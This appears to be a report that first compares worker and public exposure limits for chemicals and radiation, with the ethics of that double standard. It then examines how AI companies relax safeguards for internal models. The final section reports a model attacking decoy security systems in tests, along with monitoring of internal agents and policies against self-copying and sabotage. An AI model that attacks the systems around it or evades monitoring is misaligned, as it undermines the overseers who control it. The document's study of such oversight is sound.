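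The allowance for differences between people explains little of the gap, as the EPA's assessment of benzene's effects on blood cells shows. From a study of Chinese workers, the agency estimated that a noticeable fall in white blood cells could begin at about 7.2 ppm, or 23 milligrams per cubic metre. It adjusted this to 8.2 milligrams for continuous exposure, then divided by 300 to get a reference concentration for the public of 0.03 milligrams. The 300 includes a factor of 10 for differences between people, along with allowances for gaps in the evidence. OSHA's limit, after the same adjustment for exposure time, is about 38 times the reference concentration. Using 5 instead of 10 for differences between people would still leave it about 19 times as high.

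The European guidance treats carcinogens without a safe threshold separately, suggesting indicative tolerable risks of about 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in a million for the public. This difference in accepted risk is explicit and would remain even if both groups were equally healthy. The suggested worker figure is still ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that the EPA uses as its upper level for the public.

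### The EPA sets its own workplace limits

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 and named workers among the groups whose risks the EPA must consider when it evaluates a chemical. This led the EPA to regulate workplaces that OSHA already covered, and the two agencies soon had different limits for the same workers.

Methylene chloride, a paint stripper and metal cleaner, became the main test case. In 2019 the EPA banned it in consumer paint strippers but not in commercial ones. Labour and environmental groups challenged the omission, and the court in *Labor Council v. EPA* held that it was too early to rule on commercial uses. Meanwhile, in 2020, the EPA reviewed 53 uses of the chemical and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*.

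The EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. The rule set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 ppm, compared with OSHA's 25 ppm, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA's 15-minute limit was 16 ppm, compared with OSHA's 125 ppm.

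On September 15, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, and sent the matter back to the EPA. It also rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation. OSHA's 25 ppm is again the federal limit for most workplaces that use methylene chloride.

The court held that the EPA had to judge each use of the chemical separately instead of making one finding for the chemical as a whole. It also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Jones writes that the judges found too little evidence for this assumption and thought it conflicted with OSHA's standards. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the EPA had already told the court in 2025 that it no longer defended either position.

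The dispute over protective equipment bears on whether OSHA's looser limit means accepting more risk to workers or only protecting them by different means. Workers in air with 25 ppm of vapour can breathe in a much lower concentration if they wear respirators that remove most of it, but only if the respirators fit well and stay on. The court required the EPA to support its assumption about respirator use with evidence, but did not decide how well workers use them.

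Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects, partly because TSCA demands "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the one courts apply to most federal regulations. The EPA can still set workplace limits, however, and the position in late 2026 varies by chemical:

- **Asbestos.** A limit of 0.005 fibres per cubic centimetre has applied since November 2024 at plants that use asbestos to make chlorine, according to a court filing by the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group. OSHA's limit is 0.1, or 20 times higher. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos rule because no challenger had proved a right to sue. As Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes, the judges never reached the merits.
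- **Perchloroethylene.** The EPA set a limit of 0.14 ppm for this degreasing solvent, compared with OSHA's 100 ppm. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit paused a lawsuit so that the agency could revise the limit, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). Employers now have until September 2027 to comply.
- **Carbon tetrachloride.** The law firm Bergeson & Campbell gives the same September 2027 deadline for this solvent. The EPA planned to propose changes to both solvent rules, according to Duvall, Carra and Morrow (2026), in *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

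### Reasons and institutional history

Exposure time is the best-supported reason for looser workplace limits. For benzene, it explains a factor of 4.4 to 6.5, depending on whether the calculation uses breathing volume or hours, without assuming that workers should bear more risk. Workers' better average health might justify another factor of 2. Even that is generous, because the REACH factor is meant for chemicals with a safe threshold, and the EPA's cancer estimate assumes that benzene has none. Together the two reasons account for a factor of roughly 9 to 13 out of a total of 71 to 246, which leaves a factor of about 5 to 28 unexplained.

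The benefits workers get from their jobs might justify part of the remaining difference between the limits. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a presumption that workers will accept more risk because they earn an income from it. But this presumption does not establish how much more risk they will accept, and OSHA did not use any such figure to calculate the benzene limit.

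Methylene chloride shows how much institutions can affect limits. The EPA's and OSHA's limits differed by a factor of 12.5 even though both protected workers, so differences in hours, health or consent between workers and the public cannot explain the gap. It came from different laws, assumptions about protective equipment and dates, since OSHA's limit goes back to 1997. The court's ruling means that 2 ppm cannot be assumed correct. But asbestos is a second example, with a 20-fold difference between two limits for workers.

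Other bodies have set or proposed lower benzene limits than OSHA's. The EU lowered its workplace limit to 0.2 ppm in April 2026. In the United States, a professional body for workplace health specialists proposed a guideline of 0.02 ppm, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Impact of Revising the Benzene Threshold Exposure Limit* (2022). On the EPA's figures, a 45-year career at that level would add a risk of about 2 to 8 in 100,000, which is within the range the agency accepts for the public. Some employers might be unable to meet such a low limit, which would be a legitimate reason for a higher one. But feasibility changes with technology, and OSHA's limit still reflects its judgement from 1987.

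## Do the reasons for protecting workers less hold up?

Limits for workers are looser than limits for the public partly because workers are exposed for fewer hours and include no children. For radiation and benzene, the rest of the gap exists because regulators accept more risk for workers, and scholars have argued for more than 40 years about whether anything justifies this.

In *Worker/Public Protection* (1981), Derr, Goble and colleagues found a double standard that protected workers less than the public in a significant portion of all technologies, in countries with very different economic and political systems. They examined four justifications for it (utility, ability, consent and compensation) and concluded that all four support it. They still called the double standard a problem, because it took a significant and poorly understood toll on health and raised questions of social and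 economic justice. They discussed what to do about it in *Responding to the Double Standard of Worker/Public Protection* (1983).

The gaps persist. Moffa (2025), in *Shifty Air*, compared OSHA's workplace limits with the EPA's outdoor standards for four common pollutants.

| Pollutant | EPA, outdoor air | OSHA, workplace air |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.15 µg/m³ over three months | 50 µg/m³ over eight hours |
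| Carbon monoxide | 9 ppm over eight hours | 50 ppm over eight hours |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.1 ppm over one hour | 5 ppm at any moment |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.075 ppm over one hour | 5 ppm over eight hours |

The averaging periods differ for three of the pollutants, so the raw ratios can be misleading. OSHA's limit for lead is 333 times the EPA's, but exposure at that limit for 40 hours a week averages about 12 µg/m³ over all 168 hours, or about 80 times the EPA's figure. Both agencies use eight-hour averages for carbon monoxide, and the workplace limit is 5.6 times as high.

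### Exposure and risk

A higher exposure limit does not always mean a higher risk. Workers who breathe twice the concentration for half the time may have the same chance of illness as the public. Persson (2008), in *Occupational and non-occupational health risks*, uses this distinction between exposure and risk to decide which defences of the double standard are relevant. Facts about hours and doses are enough to justify a higher limit if the risk is the same, but a greater risk also requires a moral justification.

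Persson also argues that the moral reasons apply to certain activities, not to employment as such. A firefighter may have a good reason to enter a burning building, but that doesn't justify exposing the fire department's employees to more asbestos in their offices than a library would tolerate. The radiation rules for caregivers fit this view, since they allow higher doses for people who are not at work.

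### Consent

Most people accept that someone may choose to take a risk that others may not impose on them. A plant's neighbours never agreed to its emissions, whereas its technicians applied for their jobs and can resign. Even the philosopher Shrader-Frechette, a persistent critic of the double standard, accepts in *Workplace Pollution* (2001) that involuntary risks should meet stricter requirements. Some ethicists go further and hold that informed consent is enough to make dangerous work ethical.

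Shrader-Frechette objects that many workers in dangerous jobs have not chosen them freely. A free choice requires that workers know the hazard and have other acceptable jobs available. She writes that in the coalfields of Appalachia, absentee corporations controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights and the only jobs. A miner there could understand the dangers perfectly, earn a generous wage and still have no alternative except to leave the region.

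MacCarthy (1982), a former OSHA economist, looks at the labour market as a whole in *A Review of Some Normative and Conceptual Issues in Occupational Safety*. Most people have to work and can choose only among the jobs that exist, so some must take the dangerous ones. Their options are often so limited that nobody needs to coerce them, though MacCarthy does not compare them to military draftees.

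Workers may also be poorly informed about the risks. The economist Kip Viscusi, who defends higher pay as compensation for risk, wrote in 1983 that few firms tried to inform workers comprehensively and that none told them their average yearly chance of being killed. The most common message was that people were safer at work than at home. Shrader-Frechette calls this misleading because homes contain the very old and the very young, and because a mine is more dangerous than the average workplace.

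Her most striking case is the Mound nuclear site in Ohio, which a contractor ran for the US Department of Energy. From 1991 to 1994, the contractor left workers' biological samples unanalysed while those workers cleaned up dangerous materials. When it analysed the samples, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, a radioactive metal. It kept the results from the department for another nine months. Nobody was measuring the workers' doses during the cleanup, so they could hardly have consented to them.

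These cases show that consent is often defective, but they don't show that it never counts. Shrader-Frechette concedes that consent and compensation make a questionable act less bad. She also thinks the case for the double standard would be much stronger if the law tried to guarantee the conditions for informed consent. US rules already require employers to teach radiation workers about health risks, and a technician with offers from several hospitals has choices that the Appalachian miner lacked.

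Consent can support some difference between the limits for workers and the public, but even valid consent does not show whether that difference should be a factor of two or twenty. Persson's doctoral thesis, *Workplace Ethics*, argues that no exact line separates voluntary from non-voluntary agreements in employment. Even an exact line would not settle how much moral weight a voluntary agreement deserves.

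A worker's consent also doesn't cover anyone else. *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (Shrader-Frechette and Persson, 2001) reports the objection that radiation workers' children may bear genetic effects. (Lars Persson, of the Swedish Radiation Protection Institute, is not the Persson who distinguishes exposure from risk.) The paper also notes that nobody has conclusively demonstrated hereditary damage from radiation in humans, so the objection rests on precaution.

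Shrader-Frechette and Persson also criticise how international standards handled workers' agreement to temporary changes in dose limits. The 1996 standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency let workers' representatives agree for them "where appropriate". The agreement covered only the need for a change, not the decision to make it.

### Higher pay

Economists call the extra wage for a dangerous job a compensating wage differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who argued that wages vary with hardship, so the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs tend to even out. On this theory, extra pay also encourages safety, because the owner of a dangerous factory can save money on wages by making it safer. Workers who care more about income than safety can choose the riskier jobs, and one strict limit for everybody would remove that choice.

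Viscusi and other defenders admit that the market fails if workers do not know the risks, so they recommend educating them. Shrader-Frechette calls this the "exploitation-avoidance argument" because its defenders assume that education and fair pay together are enough to prevent exploitation. She replies that a well-informed and well-paid worker may still have had no other way to earn a living. She also cites evidence that people become less willing to accept extreme risks as their incomes rise. If so, workers may take dangerous jobs more because they are poor than because they have weighed the risks and decided the extra pay is worth it.

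The evidence on whether the premium exists is mixed. Many dangerous jobs pay badly because they require little skill, so a fair comparison has to allow for differences in skill. A 1986 study by Robinson, quoted in Hughes's *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* (2018), did this and found "somewhat higher wages" in hazardous jobs than in comparable safe ones. But Shrader-Frechette and Persson cite research from the early 1980s by Graham and Shakow, who looked at groups of workers separately. They found a premium for workers who were young, white, male, unionised and college-educated, but none for workers who were older, non-white, female, non-union or less educated.

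Both findings could be correct. If half the workers in dangerous jobs earned an extra $4,000 a year and the other half earned nothing extra, researchers would measure an average premium of $2,000. That average would not justify a looser limit for the workers who received no premium. But the research by Graham and Shakow is more than 40 years old, and estimates of the premium vary widely. In one comparison that Shrader-Frechette cites, the Australian premium for the risk of a fatal injury was nearly three times the American one.

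Money may also be unable to compensate workers for the most serious harms. MacCarthy writes that an insurance payment can restore the owner of a damaged car to their earlier position, but a dead worker cannot receive anything. Few people with a permanent disability would consider any realistic payment as good as being able to walk or breathe. An economist can answer that the wage premium pays for a small probability of death, not for death itself. That is accurate for each worker, but in a large workforce the same small probability makes some deaths almost certain.

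### Extra pay in place of safety measures

Hughes, a business ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that higher pay rarely excuses an employer for leaving out a safety measure, even if workers understand the risk and prefer the money.

Hughes's argument extends the doctrine of double effect to risk. The doctrine holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it, as an end or as a means, than when they merely foresee it. In one example, a couple at a mountain cabin pay a courier 50% extra to bring them truffles on a dangerous road during a storm. The courier has safer work available and makes the trip only for the extra money. Taking the risk is how the courier earns the premium, so on Hughes's account the courier intends the risk. Another courier drives up the same mountain with supplies for a medical clinic, also for 50% extra. If that courier goes to help the patients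 and asks for the extra money only because it seems fair, the danger is a side effect.

Hughes draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. People with plans for the future cannot rationally agree to risk their lives just for higher pay, so an employer should not make an offer that depends on it. Hazard pay is acceptable only if workers need the money for something as important as their family's survival, or if they have good reasons besides pay to prefer the job, such as the skill it requires or its value to society. Gemstones that people want only as status symbols might therefore have to stay in the ground.

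Skilled and useful work can still fail this test if the employer saves money on safety. American tree-care companies hire contract climbers at higher daily rates for unusually dangerous climbs. Regular climbers use the same skills in safer conditions, so the premium is the only reason to prefer the contract work. Hughes concludes that the companies should spend the money on making the climbs safer. An employer may take the cost of a safety measure into account in only three cases:

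- Workers need the hazard pay to meet basic needs or, if the job could kill them, to survive.
- The measure would improve safety so little that workers would not mind its absence.
- The measure would cost so much that a socially necessary industry could not stay in business.

By this standard, a nuclear plant could offer skilled maintenance work that involves some radiation, but it could not pay workers a bonus to accept a dose that affordable shielding would prevent. In practice the standard is close to ALARA, although it is based on the worker's reasons for accepting the dose rather than on the balance of costs and benefits.

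Critics can question whether the truffle courier really intends the risk, since the courier would happily keep the premium if the storm stopped. Hughes answers that, under the agreement, the courier earns the premium by being exposed to danger. That answer will not persuade anyone who rejects the doctrine of double effect, which Hughes acknowledges is controversial. The exception for desperate workers is also awkward because it allows employers to offer the most danger where people have the fewest alternatives, which is where Shrader-Frechette considers consent weakest. Hughes still requires valid consent, fair pay and reasonable precautions in such places, but valid consent may be hardest to obtain there.

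### Benefit from the work

People who gain from a hazardous activity seem to have less reason to complain than people who only bear its risks. A plant's workers earn their living from it, while some of its neighbours may get nothing. Utilitarians can also argue that the double standard is efficient, because strict workplace limits can reduce production and leave less money for new jobs, health care and education.

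MacCarthy replies that the benefits of risky work can go to people who don't do it. If a company saves money by accepting more dangerous conditions, its customers pay lower prices and its owners earn higher profits. Hang gliders may enjoy the danger, and coffee drinkers enjoy the coffee, but workers get nothing they want from breathing toxic chemicals and may feel like "sitting ducks". Their only benefit is usually their wages, so this defence depends on the same disputed evidence as the argument from higher pay.

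The defence is more convincing when the work matters to the worker in some other way. Hughes gives the example of someone who could teach but becomes a firefighter because society needs firefighters. The defence would therefore justify a higher limit for rescue work more easily than for routine production, which again supports Persson's view that the reasons apply to particular activities.

### Healthier adults

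If workers can tolerate more exposure than the general population, a higher limit may leave both groups at the same risk and so need no moral defence. But differences in age and health explain only a small part of the gap between worker and public limits, for both radiation and chemicals.

A workforce's good health may reflect whom the company hired rather than how safe the workplace is. Shrader-Frechette writes that many companies used genetic tests to hire only the healthiest applicants. Such screening could make it more accurate to assume that workers are healthier than the public, but it would exclude people from jobs and let employers look for hardier workers instead of reducing the hazard.

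### Training and monitoring

Training can reduce risk. A worker who knows how to handle a leaking container is less likely to have an accident with it, so a trained person can work near a hazard that would be too dangerous for a visitor. But once someone has received 20 mSv, training doesn't lower their risk of cancer from that dose. If training helps workers avoid some of the radiation, they receive a lower dose and have less need of a high limit.

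Monitoring can justify a higher stated limit because it reduces uncertainty about the dose. Suppose a regulator wants nobody to receive more than 20 mSv. If it relies on calculated doses, which might be too low by a factor of two, it must cap them at 10 mSv. With badges accurate to within 10%, it can allow readings of up to about 18 mSv. The limit almost doubles, while the highest dose anyone can actually receive stays at 20 mSv. The argument therefore supports a smaller safety margin but not a higher actual dose.

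Medical tests can do more when they catch damage before it becomes permanent, which is the benefit Justice Stevens saw in them for benzene. Many workplace injuries do not allow this. MacCarthy notes that lung and hearing damage is often permanent, and that treatment to remove lead from the body can be worse than the poisoning. A dosimeter records radiation but cannot show whether a cancer has begun. For such hazards, monitoring mainly makes a limit enforceable, and the limit needs a separate justification.

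Enforcement also depends on who measures exposure. Shrader-Frechette describes repeated failures at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, which have employed about 600,000 people. The Fernald site had complete exposure data for only 150 of its several thousand workers, and its operators put the accuracy of their dose monitors at plus or minus 100%. Contractors applied "correction factors" that lowered badge readings, sometimes to below zero. The department admitted that it had often recorded missing doses as zero. Staff who reported safety problems risked harassment and losing their jobs or security clearances.

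These were mostly weapons sites with a long history of secrecy, and the department policed its own safety, so they are poor evidence about civilian plants under NRC inspection. But they show how a higher limit can lose its justification without any change in the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, recommended outside regulation of the sites. In 2000, President Clinton promised that when sick workers claimed compensation, the government would assume that any doses missing from their records had been at the maximum level.

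### Small numbers

A hazard that reaches a few hundred workers will kill fewer people than one that exposes a whole city to the same risk. If each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 among ten people and 10,000 among ten million. A regulator with a limited budget has good reason to protect the larger group first.

MacCarthy separates the question of whether a risk is too great for the person who faces it from the question of whether society should accept the total number of deaths. The size of the group affects only the total. A worker with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying is no safer when few others share that risk. The small size of the exposed group can therefore justify giving a hazard lower priority, but it does not mean that the people in the group deserve less protection.

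Workers as a whole are also a large group. Shrader-Frechette cites estimates from 1995 that 7,000 to 11,000 Americans died each year from injuries at work and another 62,000 to 86,000 from diseases caused by their work. She thinks these deaths attracted so little attention partly because they amounted to less than one in a thousand of the workforce.

A limit on individual doses may not reduce total harm. Suppose a repair job would give one worker 100 mSv. If the employer divides the job among five people, each receives 20 mSv and stays within the ICRP's average yearly limit. On the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of cancers is about the same, and it may rise if handovers take extra time. Reducing the total harm requires shielding, remote tools or a shorter job.

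### The cost of protection

Protecting workers can cost more than protecting the public because workers are closest to the source. Fumes concentrated beside a machine may be much weaker by the time they reach the street, so meeting the outdoor standard indoors could require new equipment or even force a factory to close. OSHA's feasibility test partly reflects this. By contrast, the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets standards for common outdoor pollutants.

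Moffa, a law professor at the University of Maine, accepts that these different legal duties may partly explain the gap, but he finds no adequate justification for Congress writing the laws differently. Egalitarian critics add that a business should pay the full cost of the risks it creates. By their reasoning, a factory that can make a profit only by exposing its staff to more pollution is passing part of its costs on to them.

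Experience abroad suggests that some protection is more affordable than companies claim. Shrader-Frechette reports that German workplace limits were often at least ten times stricter than American ones, although the two countries had many of the same industrial problems. She also reports that German productivity was among the highest in the world. Her sources are decades old, however, and she points out in discussing the Soviet Union that strict limits do little if nobody enforces them.

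Hughes offers a workable test for when cost can justify a risk to workers. Industrial weaving exposes workers to cotton dust, which can cause a serious lung disease, and no mill can remove all of it. Mills may still operate because society needs clothing, but they must use every effective control the industry can afford and may not pay workers more to accept the dust instead. Cost can justify only the risk that remains after those controls, and only until something better is feasible, so it cannot justify keeping an old limit once cheaper controls become available.

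### When lower protection is defensible

A rule that lets workers bear more risk than the public is easiest to defend when it meets five conditions:

1. The extra risk falls on the person who accepts it.
2. That person understands the risk and can refuse it without losing their livelihood.
3. They gain something from the activity that makes the risk reasonable to accept.
4. Someone monitors them with a measure that tracks the harm, and acts on the results.
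5. People outside the workplace remain protected at the public level.

Few people dispute that outsiders should keep their full protection, or that one person's consent cannot cover a risk to somebody else. There is much more disagreement about when a worker is able to refuse. Defenders of market wages usually think it is enough that the worker was informed and took the job, while Shrader-Frechette also requires realistic alternatives. People also disagree about whether money is a sufficient gain. Viscusi thinks it can be, but Hughes would usually require another reason for doing the work. Hughes would also add a sixth condition, that the employer has already taken every feasible precaution.

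Hardly anyone opposes monitoring as a safeguard, but whether it justifies protecting workers less is disputed. Some critics would reject the double standard even if it met every condition. In a 1992 assessment summarised by Shrader-Frechette and Persson, Silini judged the system of radiation protection ethically sound overall but still proposed giving workers the same protection as the public.

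## Which safeguards do AI companies relax for their own staff, and why?

AI companies mostly relax the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model, so staff may get weaker refusals, fewer filters and more powerful tools than customers do. Companies do not relax safeguards against misalignment in the same way. For example, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour before it extended similar monitoring to the public version of its Astra model in September 2026.

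### How an internal model differs from the public one

The table below is based on a comparison by Kwon and Casper. Its right-hand column lists what companies sometimes allow, so a given internal model may have only some of these features.

| | Public version | Internal version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trained to refuse harmful requests | Sometimes helpful-only |
| Filters | Content filters and usage restrictions | Fewer restrictions |
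| Tools | Limited permissions through a set interface | May run code, edit experimental code and start training runs |
| Settings | Tiered, metered and logged access | Staff may change the model's standing instructions and its links to other software |
| Data | Little access to sensitive company data | May include private code, business strategy and detailed records of users' behaviour |

A company can relax each of these safeguards separately, with different risks. A helpful-only model on an isolated machine might explain how to make a nerve agent, but it cannot break into other systems. A model that refuses every harmful request could still damage a company's systems by mistake if it has permission to change them. Weaker refusals and filters mainly increase the risk of misuse, while more tools and privileges also increase the risk from misalignment.

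Kwon and Casper add that an employee who can change a model's instructions might give it a harmful goal, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written prompt. Internal models may also use other AI systems with little human oversight, and the combination can behave in ways that none of the systems would alone. Because internal versions have no fixed release dates, a company may keep retraining them and connecting them to new software, so the results of a safety test in March may not hold for the version that staff use in May.

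### Testing and safety research

A filter can hide a dangerous ability from the people trying to measure it. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 out of 100 questions about making a biological weapon, but a filter blocks 95% of its answers. The model would score about 4, and a tester might conclude that it knew very little. Anyone who stole the model or found a way around the filter would have the full ability.

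Developers run some tests with safeguards off. OpenAI used helpful-only models to evaluate GPT-5.5, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Google DeepMind gave outside testers a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro without the filters for the subject they were testing.

Tests for misalignment raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes placing decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests in a simulated environment and set its safeguards to monitor without blocking. If the safeguards had blocked the attempts, the results would have reflected them as well as the model.

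This reason justifies access for the people who run the tests, on isolated machines, until the tests are finished. At a large developer, that is probably dozens of people, not thousands.

Safety researchers need unrestricted models for longer than testers do. Someone who designs a filter needs examples of the answers it should block, and someone who studies refusal training needs a model without it for comparison. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic gave safety testing as its example of work that might require adjusted safeguards. There are more safety researchers than testers, but a company can still ask each researcher to apply for access that expires. The argument is much harder to extend to the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where the bioweapon filters were off.

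### Early access for defenders

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that a model like Astra, which can find security flaws, is useful to the people who fix them only if they get it before attackers have something similar. Soon after, while OpenAI was testing Astra on V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, the model found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began reporting them to V8's maintainers.

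The argument for giving defenders a head start supports relaxing only cybersecurity safeguards, since defenders don't need a model that will discuss nerve agents. Most of these defenders, who could number in the thousands, work outside AI companies, maintaining browsers, operating systems and the networks of hospitals and banks. The argument therefore gives an AI company's staff no special claim to access, except for its own security team. The head start ends when attackers get comparable models.

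### Finding faults before release

Ordinary work can reveal faults, especially rare ones, that planned tests miss. If a model does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing it, while a trial of 54,000 would almost certainly show it at least once. OpenAI used slightly more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to simulate how Astra would behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

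Testing a product before release is a reason to give hundreds or thousands of staff access to it, but not to remove their safeguards. Testers learn most by using the version that customers will get. This reason also depends on a planned release, so it cannot justify long-term use of a model that the company intends to keep for itself.

Early use inside the company can also expose other people to the faults it is meant to find. The Future of Life Institute warns that internal deployment is usually when a highly capable system can first interact with the outside world over long periods. A small trial with restricted tools limits that danger better than giving the model to every team at once.

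### Speed and convenience

The remaining reason is commercial. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. They argue that companies accept the risk of weaker safeguards in return for better performance because they know their employees and control the environment.

Safeguards have drawbacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI also warned users that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to cybersecurity.

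Convenience does not justify treating employees differently from customers, who would also like fewer interruptions. It could also justify relaxing safeguards for the whole workforce, with no end date. The company still has to show that staff are less likely to cause harm, or that it has other measures to contain the harm.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute surveyed companies in summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026, and asked three questions about internal deployment each time:

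1. Did outside safety tests take place before or after broad internal deployment?
2. What level of safety testing does the company require for broad internal deployment?
3. Which safeguards does it require for such use?

In the 2026 edition, "broad" meant that many teams had access for normal use, not counting teams that were testing or developing the model.

| Survey | Companies that took part | Outside tests | Requirements for internal use |
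|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), xAI, OpenAI | One partly before, one after | One less strict than for release, one no formal requirements, OpenAI cited its framework |
| Winter 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | One before, one partly before, one after | One the same as for release, one no formal requirements, OpenAI cited its framework |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | One before, one after | Z.ai less strict than for release, OpenAI described its own approach |

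"Partly before" means that outsiders had finished testing for hacking ability, scheming and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out its own circumstances). In every survey, one company said that outside tests finished only after broad internal deployment, so those tests could not have protected anyone during the first weeks of internal use.

Several large companies did not take part. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies graded in winter 2025 had answered, which leaves Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the three that had not. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

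The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) allowed participating companies to leave questions blank, so a missing answer does not show that a company has no safeguards. The answers are also self-reported.

The third question produced the widest range of answers. In the summer 2025 survey, one company selected all five safeguards on offer:

- filters or similar measures against misuse
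- temporary access to helpful-only models, for staff who apply with a research need
- logs of all internal use, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity
- live monitoring that can edit or replace suspicious outputs

Another company selected only the logs. In the winter survey, one company selected the filters and the restriction on helpful-only models, and another selected that restriction and the logs. Anthropic replied that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product, the type of harm and the use. Outsiders cannot check whether this is accurate. In 2026, Z.ai selected everything on the list except the restriction on helpful-only models.

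OpenAI's answers changed the most. In both 2025 surveys it wrote that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. By summer 2026 it considered internal deployment a concern at High, one level lower, if the model was good at hacking. Its concern was that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research might plausibly succeed in doing so, "not because of misuse".

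### What the written policies require

OpenAI bases its rules on what a model can do. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it could open a new route. METR, which evaluates AI models, quotes the criteria for biology in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A High model could help someone with basic training make a known biological threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

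OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a High-capability model before deploying it. A Critical-capability model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A High-capability model also needs security controls during development, but staff may be able to use it before the safeguards for customers are finished.

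Cybersecurity is an exception, because a High rating there also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The framework's examples include having a second AI monitor the agent and requiring a person to approve its actions. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that no other category triggers these safeguards and that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that they work.

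Google DeepMind draws the clearest line between staff and the public. For dangerous abilities that people might misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now to deal with misuse by insiders. The framework also requires security measures to protect the model from theft.

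Google DeepMind treats misalignment differently. Once a model is capable enough to raise concern, the company's rules also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building Google's own security systems. A Google review body must accept the remaining risk before such a use begins. Google DeepMind says it has separate rules because the two dangers could cause severe harm through different kinds of deployment. That is a reasonable basis, though it relies on the background checks working.

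Anthropic depends more on disclosure. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, it must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

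If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the risk is significantly higher. If it made that decision three weeks after staff began using the model, staff could use it for more than seven weeks before the analysis was published. An extra analysis can also be required when a public model is better at helping people make biological weapons, but that improvement doesn't trigger one for an internal model.

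Anthropic also proposes stricter measures against insiders, but only as recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not get much help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says this argument must account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces", and that the controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It says it cannot commit to the full recommendations alone, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

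Other companies publish less. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to give the authorities summaries where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring and controlling internal deployment at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai's survey answers suggest that some companies do more than they publish.

### Mythos Preview, Model 2 and the Astra pause

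Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic may never release Model 2. It told Axios that the model was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. But staff used Model 2 for coding, agent tasks and producing data, which is more than evaluating an experiment and counts as deployment by Kwon and Casper's definition.

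None of the narrower reasons for relaxing safeguards justifies this use of Model 2. Few of these staff were measuring its dangerous abilities, outside defenders did not have it, and Anthropic had no planned product to test for faults. The main benefit was better work. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. This does not show that Model 2 lacked safeguards, and Anthropic discussed it in a public risk report. But under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

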